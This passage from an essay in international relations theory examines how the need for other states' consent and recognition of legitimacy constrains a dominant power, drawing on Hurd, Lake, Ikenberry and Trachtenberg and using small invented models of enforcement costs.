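# Legitimacy and the consent of other states as a check on a dominant power

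## Unipolarity, legitimacy and the reasons states comply

Very powerful states often fail to get what they want from weaker ones. Martha Finnemore (2008) examines this puzzle in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*. It is puzzling if power means soldiers, money, territory and technology, as it usually does in the study of international relations. Russia had more land and China more soldiers, but the United States came out of the Cold War far stronger overall than any other country, and no other government could stop it by force. Its policies still ran into trouble. Finnemore, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this is partly because a dominant state needs other states to accept its power as rightful, and they can refuse.

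In the version of the essay published in the book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), she attributes much of the American frustration to domestic politics, poor choices by leaders and bad luck. Her argument concerns only the rest, which may be large or small.

### Unipoles and balancing

A unipole is a state so much stronger than every other that no rival or realistic coalition can match it. The term refers only to resources. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, give the usual test for a "pole". The state must command an especially large share of the resources that states use to get their way, and it must excel in all of the following: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. A system is unipolar when only one state meets this test. By their figures for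 2006, the United States had 27.5 percent of world GDP at current prices and 46 percent of the world's military spending, which amounted to about 4 percent of its own GDP. China spent less than a tenth as much on its forces.

Ikenberry and colleagues strictly distinguish a state's resources from its influence, which is its ability to get others to do what it wants. Finnemore's puzzle of why a powerful state can fail to get its way depends on this distinction. If "powerful" meant "gets its way", such a state would be a contradiction in terms.

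Other states are usually expected to balance against an overly powerful state by building up their arms or forming alliances until they match it. After the Soviet collapse, Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne, two scholars who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, predicted that new great powers would rise and that unipolarity would quickly end. Layne (2006) recalled the forecast in a year when the United States accounted for nearly half of all military spending. Balancing is difficult if no feasible coalition is strong enough, because each state that joins one earns the dominant state's hostility and gets little in return.

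Even if balancing fails, weaker states still control things that a unipole wants: airfields and ports on their territory, troops, money, votes in international bodies, and their own agreement that the unipole may lead. They can withhold these without being able to win a war against it. Refusal does not reduce the unipole's own resources, but it makes them harder to turn into results. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, wrote that NATO depends on its members' consent and that the Iraq war showed that Washington cannot simply order them to fight.

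So the need for other states' consent might still constrain a unipole when they can no longer check it militarily. That constraint might be weak, though, if the unipole can use threats to get the help that consenting states would give, or can do without it.

### Three reasons to obey

How much a refusal can hurt a dominant power depends on why states comply. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd divides the possible motives for obeying a rule into three: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed.

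In the standard example of coercion, a gunman demands a wallet and his victim hands it over, treating the gunman's "rule" only as information about what will get him shot. An interstate example arose in 2025, when members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, were due to vote on putting a price on ships' emissions. The Trump administration threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs and sanctions, and the members postponed the vote for a year. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, quotes a delegate who complained that the Americans were "behaving like gangsters".

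Self-interest is a gentler reason to comply. A shopkeeper gives correct change because cheated customers don't come back, and governments keep trade agreements for much the same reason. According to *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023), what most American allies want in trade policy is access to the US market. A government that lowers its own tariffs to get that access, and then keeps them low, is keeping a bargain that benefits it.

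A referee in an amateur football match cannot drag a player off the pitch. A player who is shown a red card leaves largely because he accepts the referee's right to send him off, which is compliance based on legitimacy. He may also want a game next week, and Hurd acknowledges that fear, advantage and legitimacy rarely occur as motives in pure form. Hurd's interstate example is the norm of sovereign non-intervention, under which states leave one another's territory and internal affairs alone. He argues that states largely take this norm for granted, which fits poorly with the idea that they follow it only out of fear or advantage. A government that never considers whether annexing a weak neighbour would benefit it is not holding back because it has calculated that the consequences would be too severe.

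Fear and self-interest run on the same arithmetic, and Hurd treats both as forms of utilitarian calculation. A risk-neutral state breaks a rule when

g > p × c

where g is what it gains by breaking the rule, p the chance of punishment and c the cost of the punishment. Threats raise p or c. A good bargain lowers g, because a state that breaks the rule also loses the benefits of keeping it. Legitimacy comes in earlier. Once a government has absorbed the belief that a rule binds it, the belief shapes what the government regards as its interest, and it may never do the sum at all, which is why legitimacy ought to save a dominant state money on enforcement.

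These distinctions are hard to apply because, as Hurd concedes, nobody can know for certain why an actor complied. The best available evidence is what happens when the pressure lapses. Hurd expects a coerced state to comply less when the enforcer isn't watching. By the same reasoning, a state that complies for the benefits should stop when the benefits end, and a state that believes in the rule should keep complying for at least a while. Hurd also assumes that a state can hold a belief as a person does, though he admits that this is contentious. In practice, a prime minister and her voters may disagree about whether Washington has any right to lead, and whose view matters more will vary from case to case.

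### Consent, acquiescence and moral approval

States consent when they willingly accept another state's leadership and could refuse it. They acquiesce when they go along out of fear, or for lack of an alternative, without accepting that the leader has a right to rule. Consent can rest on self-interest or on a belief in legitimacy. A government that follows a unipole because it likes the protection is consenting, even if it has no opinion about the unipole's right to lead, but its consent lasts only as long as the protection does.

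A signature does not show whether a party consented or was coerced. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, people in a lawless state of nature agree to hand their powers to a sovereign. Hurd still classes this as coercion, because they join out of fear of one another and obey out of fear of punishment. Treaties raise the same problem. In July 2025 the leaders of the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal with the United States, hoping, according to Walt, to keep Trump behind Ukraine. Whether they consented depends on whether they could have refused without suffering harm they could not accept, and well-informed people could disagree about how much harm a refusal would have caused.

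Public praise is even worse evidence. Several heads of government have endorsed a Nobel Peace Prize for Trump, but Walt says we will never know what leaders who flattered Trump were thinking.

"Legitimate" causes a different confusion, because in everyday speech the word expresses approval. Hurd uses it for somebody's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed, whether because of what the rule requires or because of who made it and how. He does not claim that the rule is just. One can say that European governments of the nineteenth century regarded one another's colonial possessions as legitimate and also say that colonial rule was wrong. A war might also be morally defensible but lack legitimacy, if the states whose help it needs do not believe that the attacker had a right to start it. The belief is what matters for restraining a unipole, because it leads other governments to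 help or refuse.

A sense of legitimacy can also lead states to resist. Hurd points out that a strong conviction about what is legitimate often leads people to break laws that conflict with it. A government that takes the UN Charter seriously may refuse a unipole's request for that reason.

### Balance, command and consent

The Princeton scholar G. John Ikenberry asks a similar question about whole international orders, the settled rules and arrangements that guide how states deal with one another. His *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), summarised in Georg Sørensen's *Review Essay on G. John Ikenberry. Liberal Leviathan* (2012), describes three logics that can hold such an order together. Under balance, two or more strong states keep each other in check. Under command, a leading state builds and enforces a hierarchy, as Rome and later the colonial empires did. Under consent, states (in Ikenberry's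 account, liberal democracies) agree on common rules and institutions because they want to cooperate.

Actual international orders combine balance, command and consent. The American-led order after 1945 included a coalition to balance the Soviet Union, a negotiated arrangement with the European democracies, and a "hub and spoke" system elsewhere, which Washington largely imposed. Without the Soviet Union to balance, the order rests on some mix of command and consent. Ikenberry expected a unipolar United States to rely more on hub and spoke arrangements, but still to have good reasons to work through rules, because rules add to its legitimacy and make dealings with other states easier.

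That proportion separates hegemony from empire. Hegemony is leadership by a dominant state that rests partly on consent, whereas empire rests on command. Ikenberry calls the American order "not an empire" because the United States gave its partners public goods, rules and a voice in decisions. But after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration offered to provide security for the world without being seriously bound by the world's rules, and by Ikenberry's own account many states saw the offer as a modern form of empire. They could not have distinguished hegemony from empire by measuring American military and economic power. Walt describes the second Trump administration as "predatory hegemony", which falls near the boundary between the two. He means a dominant state that squeezes allies and adversaries alike, and that weaker states tolerate because they depend on its market or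 its protection. On the definitions above, much of that tolerance is acquiescence.

### One case, and an argument about it

Nearly all the modern evidence comes from the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth write that the world had never experienced unipolarity before the current period, and Finnemore warns that generalising from it is risky and perhaps impossible, since a Nazi or Soviet unipole would have used its power for very different ends. The United States was a democracy with alliances left over from the Cold War, in a world that already had firm norms about sovereignty and borders. It is therefore hard to tell whether governments that accepted or resisted American leadership after 1991 were responding to unipolarity or to these particular circumstances. Comparing decades and issues within the American case helps somewhat, but there is no second modern unipole to compare it with.

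For at least the first decade or so, hardly anyone doubted that American unipolarity was real. "If today's American primacy does not constitute unipolarity, then nothing ever will," Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in *American Primacy in Perspective*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2002. As of 2026, scholars disagree sharply. Walt writes of "today's lopsided multipolarity" and calls China an economic and military peer of the United States. China's economy is larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity (a measure that adjusts for local prices), and China sells about 15 percent of the world's goods exports, compared with 8 percent for the United States.

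Brooks and Wohlforth, writing in 2023, preferred the term "partial unipolarity" because the American lead had shrunk but not disappeared. They distrust GDP as a measure of power because modern weapons depend so heavily on technology that takes decades to build up. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of the 13 kinds of military system that they count as the basis for controlling the air, the open sea and space. US firms took 53 percent of worldwide profits in high-tech sectors, while Chinese firms took 6 percent. These figures are now more than three years old, and China has advanced since then. But Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, also concludes that there is still only one pole, citing the weak resistance to American tariffs and military action in 2025.

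Part of this disagreement is about how powerful a state must be to count as a pole. Joshua Shifrinson, replying to Brooks and Wohlforth, objects that poles have never needed to be equals. He points out that Austria-Hungary counted as one in 1914, and that the Soviet Union did later, though it never caught up with American technology. He defines a pole as a state that can influence the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that Ukraine and North Korea would meet this definition, and that every system in history would be multipolar. They have a point, although their own threshold is high enough that a state can face serious constraints and still count as the only pole.

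Other disagreements are about facts. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) argue in *The Unipolar Delusion* that the unipolar era is over, citing the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The bombing did great damage, yet Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and in June the United States settled for a memorandum that left the main conflict unresolved. The war is good evidence that American influence is limited, but it is weaker evidence that unipolarity has ended, since the United States also failed to pacify Afghanistan and Iraq when its primacy was much less in doubt.

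A government that can turn to China can refuse Washington more easily than one with no alternative, so a refusal in the 2020s may owe as much to China's strength as to any loss of American legitimacy. Refusals from the 1990s and early 2000s, when the United States had no comparable rival, are a better test of whether legitimacy matters. Walt, too, expects no vast coalition against the United States, so the camps are closer on this point than their labels suggest.

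None of these writers credits the United States with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for a state to secure the outcomes it wants against all others and to keep that position. Such a lead may not be possible. A unipole has no equal, but it can still fail to get its way.

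## How recognition makes rule cheaper

A ruler who relies on threats has to keep finding out who is disobeying and punishing enough of them to frighten the rest. A dominant state's enforcement cost is what it spends on watching, threatening, punishing or paying others so that they comply. Hurd expects this cost to be enormous in any order that rests mainly on fear. It also grows over time, because coercion breeds resentment and each threat makes its target less likely to comply next time without another one. He thinks this is why few complex societies run mainly on force, though probably all of them use some.

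Taxation illustrates the alternative, because every government needs taxes and many taxpayers could cheat. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the University of Washington, studied how rulers raise revenue in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), with cases from republican Rome to the Australian income tax. She calls what most taxpayers do "quasi-voluntary compliance". It is voluntary because people choose to pay, and only "quasi" because the state punishes the evaders it catches. They are willing to pay if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect other people to pay too. A revenue office that can count on this can save its inspectors for the people who cheat anyway.

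Levi (2009), in *The Democratization of Compliance*, judges governing by consent less costly and less dangerous than governing by coercion, although it requires a lot from governments and citizens. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, apply quasi-voluntary compliance to military enlistment as well as taxes. They add that citizens who regard their government as legitimate also vote, volunteer for the army and help to solve local problems.

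There are fewer than two hundred states, and they do much of their business in public, so a unipole can watch them more easily than a revenue office can watch millions of households. This reduces the effort that recognition can save. But no world court or police force enforces the unipole's demands, and a government can resist punishment far better than a shopkeeper can.

### Order in exchange for compliance

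In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), David Lake of the University of California, San Diego, applies the idea of a bargain between ruler and ruled to relations between states. In his account, a dominant state provides order and security to subordinate states in return for their compliance. By "order" he means some protection against violence, reasonably secure property, and an expectation that others will keep their promises. Subordinate states value these things enough to accept the dominant state's right to make the demands needed to provide them.

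Lake (2009) explains in *Regional hierarchy* that such authority is a matter of degree. A government may accept that the dominant state has the right to forbid it to form other alliances, but not the right to order it to war. The more kinds of action the dominant state can rightfully command, the more hierarchical the relationship.

Lake tested the idea on American relations with other countries from 1950 to 2000. Subordinate states spent a smaller share of GDP on defence and traded more openly, and the United States was more likely to help them in a crisis. In return, these states were more likely to follow it into war. The results show that subordinate states gain from the bargain, but not that the United States saved money on enforcement. It also paid for the protection that let its partners cut their military budgets.

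Lake gives reasons to expect savings for the leader. A base that the United States builds to protect one country can serve the neighbours at little extra cost. The United States used its bases in Panama to supply the Contra rebels in Nicaragua during the Reagan years, and to overthrow Panama's own ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989.

A dominant power can also punish one state more easily when many others accept its leadership. Fidel Castro's Cuba rejected American leadership, and in 1964 the Organization of American States voted for mandatory sanctions on all trade with Cuba except food and medicine. Cuba's neighbours thus helped Washington isolate it. In Lake's account, they helped because they accepted the American role in the region. They may also have feared ending up like Cuba.

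### How foreign leaders come to believe

Unlike Lake, who begins with what subordinate states receive, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, begin with what those states' leaders believe. They argue that a hegemon can rule with fewer soldiers and less money once the elites of other countries adopt its ideas about how the world should work, because those elites then want much of what it wants. They call this socialisation and describe several ways it can happen.

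A hegemon may persuade other states through diplomacy, cultural exchange and the education of foreign students, so that beliefs change before policy does. More often, Ikenberry and Kupchan argue, policy changes first. The hegemon uses threats or rewards to get a government to go along, and a leader who doesn't want to look like a foreign puppet then has a reason to present the policy as right in principle. People also dislike acting against their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to match what they do. Officials who spend years in institutions that the hegemon set up may absorb its outlook. After a war or a colonial conquest, the hegemon may rebuild a country's institutions itself, as the United States did in Germany and Japan, and local elites may gradually come to regard them as their own.

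Woodrow Wilson's peace programme after the First World War shows that persuasion alone may achieve little. Crowds in Britain and France cheered him, but their governments resisted much of what he wanted. Ikenberry and Kupchan blame this partly on the victory of 1918, which kept conservative coalitions in office, and partly on American isolationism, which left Wilson with no economic or military help to offer along with his principles. After 1945 the United States could offer such help, and European elites were more receptive.

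Legitimacy is a poor substitute for power at the start. If Ikenberry and Kupchan are right, a hegemon usually has to secure compliance with threats and rewards first, and needs fewer of them later, when other states comply partly because they believe its rule is legitimate.

Ikenberry and Kupchan offer suggestive evidence that socialisation makes rule easier. Britain reshaped India's political culture and relied more on coercion in Egypt, where its hold was more fragile. But the two colonies differed in many other ways, and Ikenberry and Kupchan chose their cases, which they call "plausibility probes", to learn how and when socialisation happens, not to measure how much it changes outcomes. The claim therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

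### An illustrative model

A small model makes that reasoning explicit. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A state complies with a demand if

b + pF + L ≥ c

where b is the benefit of complying, p the chance that the leader catches and punishes a defection, F the penalty, L the obligation that the state feels, and c the cost of complying. (In the earlier inequality for breaking a rule, c stood for the cost of the punishment, which is F here.)

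Suppose a state gains nothing by complying (b = 0) and loses 10, and the penalty for defecting is 20. A state that feels no obligation complies only if 20p is at least 10, so the leader must catch defectors at least half the time. If the state feels an obligation worth 6, the expected penalty need only be 4, so p = 0.2 is enough.

Suppose also that watching a state costs the leader 100p. Each state then costs 50 to watch without legitimacy and 20 with it:

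| | Obligation (L) | Chance of punishment needed (p) | Watching one state | Watching 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without legitimacy | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| With legitimacy | 6 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,000 |

Legitimacy saves the leader 1,500, or 60 percent of the total cost, even though every state in the example would still defect if nobody watched it at all.

A leader could get the same saving without any legitimacy by raising the penalty from 20 to 50, but only if states believed the threat. With p = 0.2, the expected punishment would be 10, which is enough, and the harsher threat would take no extra resources because the leader doesn't have to punish states that comply. A threat to wreck a country's economy over a minor matter is hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the leader. And if Hurd is right about resentment, harsh threats lower L, perhaps below zero, so that states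 resist demands they would otherwise have met.

A state that is paid to comply can cheat and keep the money if it isn't caught. Suppose the leader pays each state 6 and stops paying those it catches. The threat of losing the payment effectively raises the penalty from 20 to 26, but the leader still has to catch about 38 percent of defections. Watching and paying 50 states would cost about 2,220, barely less than threats alone. The benefit b in the formula is what a state gains from the act of complying, such as easier trade once it adopts its customers' product standards. Unlike a payment, b doesn't require the leader to watch the state, and in this respect it resembles L.

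### What the model omits

The model assumes that a leader can always catch a defection by spending enough on surveillance, but some kinds of help are too hard to observe. A leader can see how a government votes at the United Nations, but not how thoroughly its customs officers search for embargoed machine parts. Suppose that even the best surveillance would catch a lazy search only 30 percent of the time. Fear would then supply at most 6 of the 10 needed. A state that also felt an obligation of at least 4 would search properly, so legitimacy would get the leader help that surveillance alone could not.

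Hurd thinks coercion is quite unsuited to any task that needs creativity or enthusiasm. Even a cooperative state may do only the visible part of a task. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, but Lake regards much of this support as symbolic because they contributed few resources and often none.

A ruler may also need to monitor the agents who monitor the population. *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin 2018) uses evidence from Imperial China to explain why absolute rulers often collect so little tax. An emperor whom no law restrained could not credibly promise to leave his tax collectors' wealth alone, so it could suit him to pay them little, ask for little revenue, and let them take extra from the population without monitoring them. The problem is mainly that the ruler can't be trusted to keep promises, rather than that he lacks legitimacy,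 but it shows that a ruler with overwhelming force may still be bad at turning it into revenue.

States in the model also decide separately, whereas each of Levi's taxpayers pays partly because they expect others to. Scholz (2003), who builds on her work, likewise expects citizens to obey tax laws to the extent that other citizens and the government meet their own obligations. Lake thinks something similar holds between states, since a dominant state gets its right to punish from the group of states that accept it.

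Refusals can then spread. Suppose each state feels an obligation of 6 when all the others comply, and this falls in proportion as others drop out. To be safe, the leader sets p at 0.25, so fear supplies 5 and obligation must supply the other 5. Watching costs 1,250. Eight of the 50 states can refuse, perhaps because of domestic politics, and the rest will still comply. If a ninth refuses, the remaining 41 feel an obligation just below 5, and they all stop complying. To get them back by fear alone, the leader must spend the full 2,500.

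Real governments vary more than this, and the collapse would rarely be so complete. Some would keep complying because they need protection, and a leader short of helpers might reward the loyal ones more generously. But the example shows why a leader that relies on legitimacy might care about a small state's refusal even when it doesn't need that state's help.

Finally, the model omits the cost of gaining L. Hurd warns that legitimacy is cheaper than coercion in the long run but more expensive in the short run. If the leader in the example spends 6,000 to win an obligation of 6 from each state and saves 1,500 a year as a result, it breaks even after four years, so a government that expects to lose office in three may not try.

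Keeping other states' consent also takes some continuing spending and concessions. According to Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, the United States has offered military protection, access to its market and technology, and a willingness to consult its partners and follow agreed rules in return for its leadership. He thinks this is a good deal because he expects the alternative, an empire of client states that Washington manages one by one, to be too expensive to last. The case for legitimacy needs this comparison because winning states' consent could take more resources than it saves on watching them.

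The beliefs a state spreads can also undermine its rule. Ikenberry and Kupchan point out that liberal ideas of justice and representative government at first made British rule easier but later inspired the movements that ended it. Goodhart (2021), in *Perils of Legitimacy*, argues more generally that the principle a hegemon uses to justify its leadership affects which issues will provoke dissent later. A single number for L can't represent this, because the same principle may make a state feel obliged to meet one demand and refuse another.

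### Telling belief from interest or fear

Everybody in the model knows L, but in reality neither scholars nor leaders can observe it, and the leader's ignorance can wipe out the saving. Suppose that 25 of the 50 states feel an obligation of 12 and the other 25 feel none, so that the average is still 6. A leader that knows which are which can watch only the states that feel no obligation, which costs 1,250. A leader that can't tell them apart has to watch all 50 at p = 0.5, which costs 2,500, the same as if no state felt any obligation. If it guesses too optimistically and cuts back on watching, the states that feel no obligation defect. Rulers do guess wrongly; the Indian mutiny of 1857, for example, greatly surprised the British.

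Scholars have no easy way to tell whether states comply with a rule because they believe it is legitimate. A high rate of compliance is weak evidence, because fear and interest can produce it too. Hurd also distrusts the reasons leaders give, since some want to look like good international citizens and others like hard-headed bargainers. A government that breaks a rule and makes excuses may respect the rule or may only be pretending to. Other states that defend an institution may see it as legitimate, but somebody may have threatened or paid them.

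Hurd argues by elimination that the world doesn't look as it would if only fear or self-interest kept states inside their borders. Canada could not stop an American invasion, and many other borders are just as indefensible, so if only fear protected weak states, many should have disappeared. Writing in 1999, he could find only one state, South Vietnam, that had ceased to exist through conquest since 1945.

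Self-interest is harder to rule out as the reason states respect borders. Conquest may be unprofitable in a modern economy, voters may object to it, and a state may want to keep its trade and its good name. Hurd replies that governments take borders for granted and don't keep recalculating. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a government that already knows conquest is against its interests has no need to recalculate. And even if states do believe in sovereignty, they may not believe that a single dominant power has a right to lead them.

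Lake's measurements have the same problem. He gauges American authority over a country's security partly by the number of US troops there relative to its population, and partly by whether it has allies that the United States does not share. He reasons that a state that accepts the troops and doesn't look for other allies probably regards American influence as legitimate. By this measure the most subordinate state in 1995 was Panama, which the United States had invaded less than six years earlier. Panamanians may have welcomed the result, but the measure can't show whether they did, because a country with no other allies may be acquiescing because no other ally is available.

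The most promising evidence is compliance that continues when defection would go unnoticed. Such compliance is hard to confirm because defections that nobody notices are also missing from scholars' data. Some are discovered later, when archives open, officials leak documents, or inspectors get access they previously lacked.

But the test is too strict if it requires states to comply when no one is watching. In the model, states with an obligation of 6 would fail it, because compliance costs them 10, even though their sense of obligation saves the leader 1,500. A fairer test is whether states keep complying when the chance of punishment is too low for fear alone to hold them. In the example, these states would do so at any chance between 0.2 and 0.5. Applying this test to a real case requires at least a rough idea of what compliance cost the state and how much the punishment would have hurt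 it.

Ikenberry and Kupchan suggest looking at hegemons in decline. If other states keep following a leader's rules after it can no longer enforce them, fear is a poor explanation. But those states may be following the rules because they find them useful, and this evidence comes too late to help a leader at the height of its power.

It may be more practical to keep the threats and benefits the same and change how the leader asks. If governments refuse a bare demand but agree to the same demand after taking part in a vote on it, the difference is hard to attribute to fear. They could still be acting out of self-interest if they expect the vote to give them a say next time.

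## How institutions win consent and spread power

A vote lets other governments say no to the strongest state, so it isn't obvious why that state would ever give them one. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) looked for the reason in what the winners did after great wars, chiefly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war has suddenly gained power. It can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they will support.

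To build such an order, the winner has to address weaker states' fears that it will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thinks it can calm both fears by offering a bargain.

### Restraint in return for support

In Ikenberry's account, the leading state accepts rules on how it uses its power and gives weaker states regular ways to influence its decisions. In return, they accept its lead and join institutions that will be hard to leave. Ikenberry calls the leader's part of this bargain "strategic restraint". In his later version, in *Liberal Leviathan*, the leader also provides security and keeps trade open, and its partners tolerate its privileges as long as it stays within limits. *The Rules-Based International Order* (Trachtenberg, 2025) summarizes and disputes this later version.

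Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election under a working constitution can safely accept defeat, because the winners cannot use their victory to shut it out for good. International institutions can have a similar but much weaker effect if they stop a state from turning a temporary advantage into a permanent one.

Weaker states still have to believe that the leader will keep its word. Ikenberry expects them to believe a democracy more readily because its government debates policy in the open, so foreigners can see changes coming and lobby against them. He calls these openings "voice opportunities". He also expects institutions to go further when the winner's lead is very large, since the winner then has more restraint to offer and weaker states have more to fear without an agreement.

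These two conditions explain some of the record. In 1815 Britain proposed a general security guarantee, which failed mainly because the autocracies involved could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia, for example, ran a foreign policy so personal that nobody could rely on it. In 1945 the American lead was enormous, the main partners were democracies, and institutions flourished. But the conditions don't explain 1919 well. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach that year, and he blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on American mistakes. He may be right, but the theory has only three main cases, so it is weaker if one of them has to be explained by personalities.

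### Lending influence before a decline

A winner's lead is usually greatest just after the war, before other states recover. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book, Jervis, Nau and Schweller quote his description of the winner as "sitting on a declining power base". Rules that suit the winner may keep benefiting it after it can no longer insist on them. In 2005 Ikenberry applied the same reasoning to American unipolarity and the rise of China. In his view, American officials would have reason to loosen their commitments to shared rules only if they thought unipolarity would last forever.

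This explains the leader's interest but makes the followers' agreement more puzzling. If they expect the leader to weaken, they could wait and get a better deal later. An invented example shows when both sides would sign. Suppose that the leader and its followers have 100 disputes while the leader is at its peak and another 100 after it has declined:

| | Leader wins at its peak | Leader wins after its decline |
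|---|---|---|
| Without agreed rules | 80 | 40 |
| With agreed rules | 70 | 55 |

The leader gives up 10 wins now and gets 15 later. If it values a later win at δ times a present one, it gains from the rules when 15δ > 10, or when δ is above two-thirds. The followers gain 10 wins now and lose 15 later, so they want the rules only if their own δ is below two-thirds. The leader is lending influence and getting it back with interest, which benefits both sides only if the followers value later wins less than the leader does.

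It is plausible that the United States was more patient than the European powers in 1945, since the war had ruined them and the United States could plan ahead. If both sides are equally patient, the rules have to create some further benefit, such as less need for enforcement or a smaller risk that the leader will suddenly turn on its followers or abandon them.

A leader that restrains itself now benefits later only if its followers keep following the rules once they are strong enough to break them. If institutions can't constrain a strong state, they can't constrain followers that become strong either, and a leader that foresees this has little reason to restrain itself.

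### The settlement of 1944 to 1951

Ikenberry's main evidence is the set of institutions that the United States helped to create between 1944 and 1951. He says himself that Washington tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible, and the terms bear him out:

| Institution | What the United States accepted | What others gained | What Washington kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund and World Bank (1944) | The largest contribution, and a duty to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price | Credit, and votes on how to lend it | Around 30 percent of the Fund's votes, enough to block changes to its charter |
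| United Nations (1945) | An Assembly in which every state has one vote | A public forum, and for some a seat on the Security Council | A veto in the Security Council, like Britain, China, France and the Soviet Union |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT (1947) | Tariff cuts that applied to all members | Easier access to the American market | Freedom from a stronger trade organisation, which Congress never approved |
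| NATO (1949) | A pledge to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all | A say in decisions, which need every member's agreement | The right to choose its own response to an attack, and an American supreme commander |
| Security treaty with Japan (1951) | A continued military presence in Japan | Protection as the occupation ended | Bases, without an explicit duty to defend Japan |

The other members made concessions too. Governments that joined the International Monetary Fund gave up the right to change their exchange rates freely. In return for an American loan of $3.75 billion, Britain also promised to let holders of sterling exchange it for dollars. It began doing so in July 1947 but lost dollars so fast that it stopped after about five weeks. Washington tolerated the breach. Enforcing the terms against a bankrupt ally would have damaged the recovery that the United States was paying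 for.

The United States shared much less power in Asia than in Europe. Ikenberry gives two reasons. Western Europe, unlike East Asia, had several states of roughly equal size that could join one pact. The United States also wanted more from Europe. It hoped to unite the continent, keep communists out of power and support centrist governments, and it couldn't achieve this by force. In East Asia it was dominant and had more modest aims, so it made separate deals and kept its freedom to act. If this is right, how much power a dominant state shares depends heavily on how much willing help it needs.

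Ikenberry himself writes that the actual restraints on American policy were minimal, even in Europe. The bargain gave the allies access and regular consultation, but few ways to overrule the United States.

It is also doubtful that American leaders planned the bargain. Trachtenberg, an emeritus professor of political science at UCLA, compares Ikenberry's account with the diplomatic record. Franklin Roosevelt wanted "Four Policemen" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China) to keep the peace while every other country, even France, disarmed. In May 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister that the four could blockade a country that threatened the peace and bomb it if it still resisted. This plan relied more on command than on the consent of other states. NATO, the institution that mattered most, was founded only in 1949, after relations with the Soviet Union had broken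 down.

States can arrive at a bargain without planning one, and Ikenberry's later books describe a "rolling" process. But the postwar bargain's improvised origins weaken the claim that a strong state will restrain itself because it foresees its own decline. American leaders after 1945 needed their allies against the Soviet Union, which was a more pressing reason to please them.

### How far NATO restrained Washington

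Trachtenberg agrees with Ikenberry that NATO reassured the Europeans the United States would stay. A promise made to many countries through a permanent organisation was harder to drop than one made to West Germany alone.

Trachtenberg finds little sign that NATO made the United States more restrained. In the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviet side cut off access to the city, but they were ready to act alone. The United States had set up its own military command in Europe partly for that purpose. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, went further and called NATO a sham that disguised American domination. Trachtenberg disagrees with this too, because the American commitment was so firm that a country like France could defy Washington on political questions without worrying much about being left undefended.

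The Europeans sometimes stopped the United States. In late 1950 Washington wanted West Germany to rearm quickly and threatened to keep American combat troops off the continent unless its allies agreed. The Europeans, particularly the Germans, refused, and Washington changed course. In 1954 France rejected the European Defence Community, which President Eisenhower badly wanted, and he had to accept another arrangement.

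Trachtenberg attributes these successes to the political weight of the allies, whom the United States needed as a counterweight to Soviet power, and gives NATO as an institution little credit. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a much stronger state may have to give way when others withhold their help, but they do little to show that this requires a treaty organisation.

Both cases come from a world with two superpowers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, weaker states could no longer threaten to join the other side, which improved Washington's bargaining position. But many of them also needed less protection, and protection was a large part of what Washington had to offer. Ikenberry does not claim to know which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs by region.

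Trachtenberg also doubts that the Europeans ever accepted American leadership as legitimate. He thinks that when they deferred against their better judgement, they did so because they feared what Washington might otherwise do, which would make their deference acquiescence rather than consent. His main example is West Germany, which he says was made to accept non-nuclear status in 1963. In his contribution to Jervis and colleagues, Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues instead that Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status in other ways. Both explanations could be true, since pressure is easier to accept when it comes with benefits.

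### Recognition that only others can give

In Ikenberry's theory, the leader decides how much power to give away and tries to get a good deal in return. Finnemore thinks the leader has less control. She argues that the search for legitimacy limits unipoles in three ways, the third being that it tempts them into hypocrisy.

The first limit is that other people decide whether to believe a government's claim that its leadership is rightful. To persuade them, the government has to justify its policies in terms they accept and take some notice of their objections. Those whose agreement it wants can then set conditions, which gives other governments some influence over when the unipole can use its army without losing their support. In Finnemore's terms, legitimation diffuses power because it "lies in the hands of others".

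A unipole can reduce this dependence by making separate deals with states it chooses. Singapore supported the Bush administration's war on terrorism and got a bilateral trade agreement. The administration also tried to get around the International Criminal Court by negotiating separately with dozens of countries. Ikenberry sees such deals as tempting for a unipole because each partner is weak on its own. Separate deals can win help, but they are less likely to convince others that the unipole has a right to lead. They therefore suit a government that needs particular services more than general approval.

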